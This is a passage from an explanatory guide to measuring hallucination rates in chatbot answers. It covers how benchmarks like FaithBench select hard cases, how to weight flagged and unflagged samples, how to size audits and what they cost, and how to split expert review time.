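If an automatic judge handles the easy cases, people can concentrate on the hard ones. Bao and colleagues did this for FaithBench. They ran five automatic detectors on summaries from ten models and kept a source passage only if the detectors disagreed on at least seven of its ten summaries. People then labeled all ten. The researchers reasoned that a person's label adds little for obvious hallucinations because software can already catch them.

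The method makes models look worse than they are. GPT-4o had unwanted hallucinations in 39% of these summaries, but Bao and colleagues warn that their rates hold only for hard samples. The method also misses errors that no detector catches. If all five marked the false claim that amoxicillin treats flu as correct, they would agree, and no person would see the claim. The pool of disputed sections in Cecil and Freedman's study has the same limitation.

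Experts don't have to settle every dispute, though. Huang and colleagues recalculated their results as if experts had reviewed only a random part of the disagreements in each round. After three rounds, accuracy on the hidden claims was 90.9% when experts reviewed all the disagreements, 89.5% with three quarters, 85.3% with half and 76.2% with a quarter. A team could therefore save money by skipping a quarter of the reviews and lose only 1.4 percentage points of accuracy.

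To measure how often the chatbot is wrong, the developer also needs a random sample that includes answers nobody has questioned. A judge can make that sample more efficient. Suppose it flags 1,000 of 10,000 answers. Experts check 100 flagged answers at random and find that 80 contain an error. They check 100 unflagged ones and find three. The estimated error rate is

(10% × 80%) + (90% × 3%) = 10.7%

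The margin is about 3 points either way, compared with about 4 for a plain random sample of 200 answers. Checking 40 flagged and 160 unflagged answers would reduce the margin slightly further, because the unflagged group is much larger and uncertainty about it affects the overall estimate more. Simply averaging the two samples would give 41.5%. A developer makes the same mistake by treating a collection of hard cases as typical.

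### How large an audit to run

*CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) used GPT-4o to label answers in Arabic and English. To audit the labels, an expert in both languages labelled 180 answers without seeing GPT-4o's verdicts. The expert and GPT-4o agreed on 91.1% of them, with a margin of error of about 5 points. For each of the three datasets, with 60 answers apiece, the margin was about 9 points. GPT-4o had flagged half of the sample, so the 91.1% would need the same kind of weighting before it could be applied to ordinary answers.

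To plan an audit, a developer can use

number of answers ≈ 3.84 × p × (1 − p) ÷ margin²

where p is the share the developer expects to find. For an expected agreement of 90%, with each answer costing $20 to check:

| Margin either way | Answers needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 35 | $700 |
| 5 points | 139 | $2,780 |
| 3 points | 385 | $7,700 |
| 1 point | 3,458 | $69,160 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many answers. The developer should also decide in advance which groups need separate figures, because an audit large enough for all answers together may be too small for Arabic answers or for questions about doses.

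The margin of error accounts only for chance in which answers are sampled. If annotators find a fifth of the errors, an audit of 3,458 answers will give a precise estimate that is only a fifth of the true error rate. It is usually better to have several people check 139 answers, with sources required and suggestions from a judge, than to have one person skim thousands.

### Which method suits which situation

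Suppose the developer of the clinic's chatbot can afford 100 expert-hours a month, and that answers contain ten errors per 100. Using the invented figures for the judge and the user reports, one way to divide the time is:

| Work | Hours | Items | Errors to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers, with the judge's suggestions, 30 minutes each | 60 | 120 | 12 at most |
| The judge's flags, 6 minutes each | 30 | 300 | About 124 |
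| Screened user reports, 10 minutes each | 10 | 60 | About 57 |

Checking the random answers takes most of the time and finds the fewest errors. A manager who counted only confirmed errors would cut this work first, but without it the developer couldn't tell whether the chatbot was improving or the judge was missing more errors.

The right division changes with the question:

| Situation | Where to start | Reason |
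|---|---|---|
| A new subject or language | Experts label a few hundred answers | Nobody knows yet whether a judge works there |
| Many answers about supplied documents | A judge flags, trained generalists confirm | The evidence is at hand, so each check is quick |
| Medical or legal answers before release | A judge flags, an expert confirms, a second expert checks accepted flags | Users may act on an error before anyone reports it |
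| An error rate for publication | A random sample that several people check | Flags and reports come from unusual answers |
| A choice between two detectors | Answers on which they disagree | Where they agree, both are right or both are wrong |
| A visit that the clinic moved by phone | User reports | Only the patient and the clinic know |
| A sudden fault after an update | User reports, with an alert for repeated claims | Thousands of users will meet it before the next audit |
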